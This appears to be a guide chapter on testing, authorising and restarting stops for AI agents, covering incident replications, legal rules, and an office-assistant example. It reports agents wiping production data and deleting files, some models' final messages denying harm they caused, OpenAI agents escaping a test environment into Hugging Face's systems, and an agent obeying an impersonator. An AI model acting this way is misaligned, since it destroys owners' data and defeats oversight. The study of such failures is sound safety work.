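An owner's drill includes only the hazards the owner has thought of, but past incidents can supply others. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported incidents to test whether the reported cause produces the harm. AI agents from several companies worked through 253 reports and built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. In each replication, an agent does the reported task in an environment that contains the hazard blamed for the harm. Nearly all the replications also have a matched control without that hazard. Ordinary software then inspects the files, records or sent messages to determine whether harm occurred.

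For the Replit incident, they built a small software project under a code freeze, in which the tests used the production database. An agent that ran the tests to check its work would wipe 1,206 records. In the control, the tests used a temporary database. The agents wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the explanation that the shared database caused the data loss, although the original agent and its instructions may have differed.

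Across all the replications, agents running on five recent models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. At least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Wang, Alam and colleagues report reproducing 89%, but this figure includes 23 replications in which only older or weaker models caused harm and 16 that worked only after further changes, such as giving the agent more turns. The 53% figure is more relevant to an owner choosing a current model.

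Results varied greatly between incidents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 60 repeated sessions of the Replit case or in 30 of a case based on Yue's inbox. The same model caused harm in all 30 sessions of a replication where a recursive deletion followed links, as the script in the Claude Code incident did. By the researchers' method, 30 sessions without harm are still consistent with a harm rate of up to 11%. The inbox sessions also don't show that Yue's account was wrong, because Yue's agent may have used another model and had a different history.

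One replication shows that an agent can follow the rule of copying before deleting and still lose files. The agent reorganises documents that Apple's iCloud has moved to online storage and replaced with empty placeholders on the computer. It copies the placeholders and then deletes the originals. Codex running GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 both lost the files in all three of their sessions, and neither model detected the problem. The restoration part of a drill should therefore include opening some files, because a copy can match an empty placeholder without containing the document.

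The replications also confirm that an agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did. The final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of the 136 sessions in which it caused harm. GPT-5.6-luna did the same in 18 of its 49 harmful sessions. An owner who ends a drill by asking the assistant what it deleted could easily get the wrong answer.

Wang, Alam and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm in cases where it often recurred. Restating the rule in the user's message left harm in 67 to 80% of sessions. Warnings placed after each tool result, naming the hazard and its consequence, worked better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, though the rate for the other models was still as high as 62%. But somebody has to know the hazard to write such a warning. In separate tests, no harm occurred when a simulated user had to confirm actions,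 although this user approved only what the task required and never tired of prompts.

ROGUE-AI doesn't test stops, because nobody orders the agents to stop during a session. It also relies on AI-built simulations. When another model independently rebuilt 11 incidents, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the incident recurred. Its environments could still be a good starting point for stop drills. Engineers could send a stop order just before or during the harmful step, then use the same software to count the records lost and check how many a backup restores. Running the existing replications on one model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a company could afford to repeat such drills whenever it changes the model.

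## Who may stop an agent and when it may restart

A stop mechanism that passes every test is useless if nobody triggers it, or if the person who notices the problem isn't allowed to. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez, argues that stopping an AI system depends on rules and institutions as much as on engineering. For any stop, Perez asks what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts.

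Anyone present may press an escalator's red button, which halts the whole machine. A trapped rider is reason enough to press it, and recognising the danger takes no expertise. At a chemical plant, by contrast, trained operators carry out a staged shutdown when instrument readings pass set limits.

### One agent under four parties' control

Suppose an employee of the small firm now uses the office assistant. The employer runs the harness and holds the credentials, while two other companies provide the model and the email service. Perez's questions have a different answer for each party:

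| Party | What it can interrupt | When it may do so | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The current task, if the harness offers a stop button | When the employer's rules allow it | Which messages are missing and what the employee asked for |
| Employer | The agent's loop, schedules and credentials | At any time | The harness's logs, which may not reveal that a deletion was a mistake |
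| Model provider | The model's replies | When its contract allows it or a government orders it | Text sent to and from the model, but not what a script does afterwards |
| Email service | The agent's access to the mailbox | When its terms of service allow it | Every deletion, but not what anyone asked for |

The employee has the best evidence that something is wrong but the least power to act on it. The email service could block every deletion but can't tell a mistake from a deliberate clear-out. The employer can solve much of this problem by giving the employee a stop button and deciding beforehand who will contact the email service.

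A stop by the model provider can be far too broad. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An office assistant running on Fable 5 would have lost its model partway through a task, though it had done nothing wrong.

### Missed stops and needless stops

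Giving everyone the right to stop a machine doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In February 2026 an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped Steven McCluskey, whose shirt tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two cases aren't enough to show that the campaign made the difference, but reminding people takes little effort.

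Training doesn't solve the problem either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, yet they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

Needless stops cause harm too. Stopping an escalator suddenly can make riders fall, and Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicize its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. One British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in one year, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay.

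Restricting who may stop an agent prevents many needless stops, but it delays the response while the person who sees the danger looks for someone with authority. California's rule for oil refineries is a compromise that lets any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. On London Underground trains between stations, the passenger alarm sends a message to the driver, who decides where to stop. When smoke filled a carriage in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track. An employee who reports a runaway agent likewise needs to know at once that someone has received the report.

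A simple calculation can help an employer decide how widely to share a stop. If *p* is the probability that something is wrong, *H* the harm a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost the firm €5,000 and a needless pause €50. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability of a mistake is above about 1%, so every employee who uses the assistant should be able to pause it on suspicion alone. If the stop also locked customers out of their accounts, so that a needless one cost €2,000, the threshold would rise to about 29%. The firm could reasonably reserve that stop for a few people, as long as one of them is always available.

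The right to stop an agent shouldn't include the right to give it other orders. Perez cites an agent that took instructions from a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The harness should check who is pressing the stop button, and the button should only stop the agent.

### How often anyone stopped a harmful AI system

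Perez studied the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved disagreements by reviewing the incidents personally or applying rules set in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

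In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies, service providers, regulators and courts stopped it in 209 incidents, and technical controls acting inside the system in real time stopped it in the other 32.

The 80% figure is the share of recorded incidents that involved no stop, not the rate at which stop buttons fail. Perez didn't count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop, and a database of harms will miss many cases in which a quick stop prevented any harm. The finding that most recorded incidents involved no stop is still fairly secure, because resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share to about 86%.

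In 340 of the 972 incidents, people had a stop available but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but missing. Perez attributes 506 of these gaps to a lack of legal authority and 126 to a lack of technology. This split depends partly on a coding rule that classed harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

Perez defines agentic systems as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. For these systems, the gap was mostly technical, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. However, 15 of those 30 cases involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, and one involved another kind of system, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that handles email.

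The coding adds further uncertainty. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' labels for what had stopped the system matched in 80% of the retained incidents, but their labels for whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60%. Their labels for how autonomous a system was were even less consistent. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents where the models' labels matched, and changed the coding of five.

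### Seven binding requirements among forty instruments

Perez also examined 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning they let an authority order a halt, require a company to carry one out, or require a system to have a way to halt. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The survey isn't exhaustive, and it leaves out rules for particular activities, such as vehicle codes.

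Even these seven laws would rarely help an owner whose assistant is deleting mail. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. That Korean law lets government agencies request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, which lost email would seldom cause. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Among the other four, California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content.

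### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build in the stop function. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, assigns the people who oversee it.

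The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez notes that it doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. No public authority can use the stop button. Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Deployers may struggle to recognise such a risk because the provider writes the instructions and they can't inspect the model.

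Article 14 covers agents only if they count as high-risk, which mainly means AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. An assistant that archives newsletters and pays suppliers would normally not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the firm used it to rank job applicants. The firm could also take on the provider's duties by changing the assistant's purpose in this way, including having to build in a stop, even though another company still runs the model.

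Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 113 sets the dates, so firms should check its amended text before relying on any of them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law that requires AI systems to have a stop mechanism. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House on 23 July 2026. By early October, the House had referred the bill to a subcommittee but had not passed it. If Congress doesn't enact it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

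Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced a bill in response to an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill would require "developers of the most powerful AI systems" to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. The government would still depend on the company to cooperate, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

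The bill applies only to developers above set levels of computing power and revenue, so a small firm would have no duties under it. Nobody could use it to stop an assistant from emptying one mailbox, but an order against a model provider could interrupt every assistant that relies on the model.

### Duties of developers and deployers

The Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives more practical guidance, although it is voluntary. It says the agent's developer should build stop controls that work outside the model's reasoning and let people redirect an agent without ending the job. The deployer decides how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes, based on its own work and tolerance for risk.

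Whoever controls the environment an agent runs in is responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. Bengio and colleagues accept that this may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. For the office assistant, the employer controls the computer, while the email service controls the mailbox and its backups. Each could assume that the other will restore deleted mail, so the employer should settle who will do it before giving the assistant access.

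Under the guidance, developers also build the logging, and deployers protect the logs from tampering. Deployers also manage the agent's credentials and must have its identity confirmed again when the underlying model changes. Monitoring has to run independently of the agent, whoever provides it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

People with the authority to stop an agent may still hesitate. To limit this, OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity when an alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes. The safety, security and research teams assess these likely violations.

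OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under a more ordinary rule, the activity could run for hours after an ambiguous alert while staff looked for proof of danger. OpenAI's rule leads to more needless pauses but fewer missed necessary ones, which makes sense when a pause mostly causes delay and a security breach could spread to other companies.

The rule covers reinforcement learning training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools. In August 2026 OpenAI extended the monitoring to all tool use by Astra, a model it had not yet released. The rule doesn't cover customers' agents. OpenAI's own staff judge the alerts, so the rule doesn't resolve Perez's concern that AI companies decide for themselves whether the evidence justifies a stop.

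Thirty minutes is too long for an office assistant, because an agent can delete a database in seconds. The employer could keep the burden of proof but have a serious alert pause the assistant immediately, before a person decides whether it may continue.

### Keeping the agent stopped and preserving the evidence

Stopping a system doesn't ensure that it stays stopped. In July 2013 a railway engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters later shut down its locomotive to put out a fire, and the shutdown cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town, where it derailed, caught fire and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules for securing parked trains. A stopped agent needs similar precautions, because a scheduled job or a colleague who clicks "resume" can restart it.

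None of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence, so the employer needs its own rule. Many people should be able to stop the agent, but only one or two should be able to restart it, and they shouldn't be the people waiting for its work. As with a machine's emergency stop, clearing the stop should not itself restart the agent.

Suppose an employee has stopped the assistant after it deleted client correspondence. The employer should first copy the logs from the harness, the gateway and the email service, since a restart may overwrite some of them. The copy should include the conversation, the versions of the model and harness, and the assistant's permissions at the time. Cutting a computer's power can corrupt logs, so the employer should block the assistant's access first if that is enough to stop the harm.

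Next, the employer compares the log of outside effects with each service's own records, then completes, reverses or cancels every unfinished item. An email that was waiting to go out needs new approval, because the facts may have changed.

### Finding the cause and resuming with less access

The employer then looks for the cause. The logs can show which call deleted the correspondence and what was in the assistant's context, and engineers can replay the task in a test mailbox. If the assistant deletes the correspondence again, they can change one thing at a time until the deletions stop. But a few dozen replays without a deletion can't rule out a rare fault.

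Sometimes nobody can fully establish why a model chose an action. An employer could still restart the assistant if it had removed the assistant's ability to cause the same harm, for example by blocking deletions at the gateway. US regulators took a similar approach to the Boeing 737 MAX. They grounded it in March 2019 after two crashes, without setting a return date, and lifted the ban in November 2020 after specifying corrections that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. According to Perez, the grounding order didn't make the return depend on completing the accident investigation.

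Before the restart, the employer disables all the old credentials, including any the assistant created, and issues new ones. The employer also ends any remaining sub-agents and background tasks. The same clean-up is necessary if the employer retires the assistant, a subject that Bengio and colleagues leave for future work.

The assistant should resume with less access than before. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It first restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

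The office assistant could restart with permission only to read mail and suggest which messages to archive. After a week of accurate suggestions, the employer could let it archive newsletters and, later, move them to the trash.
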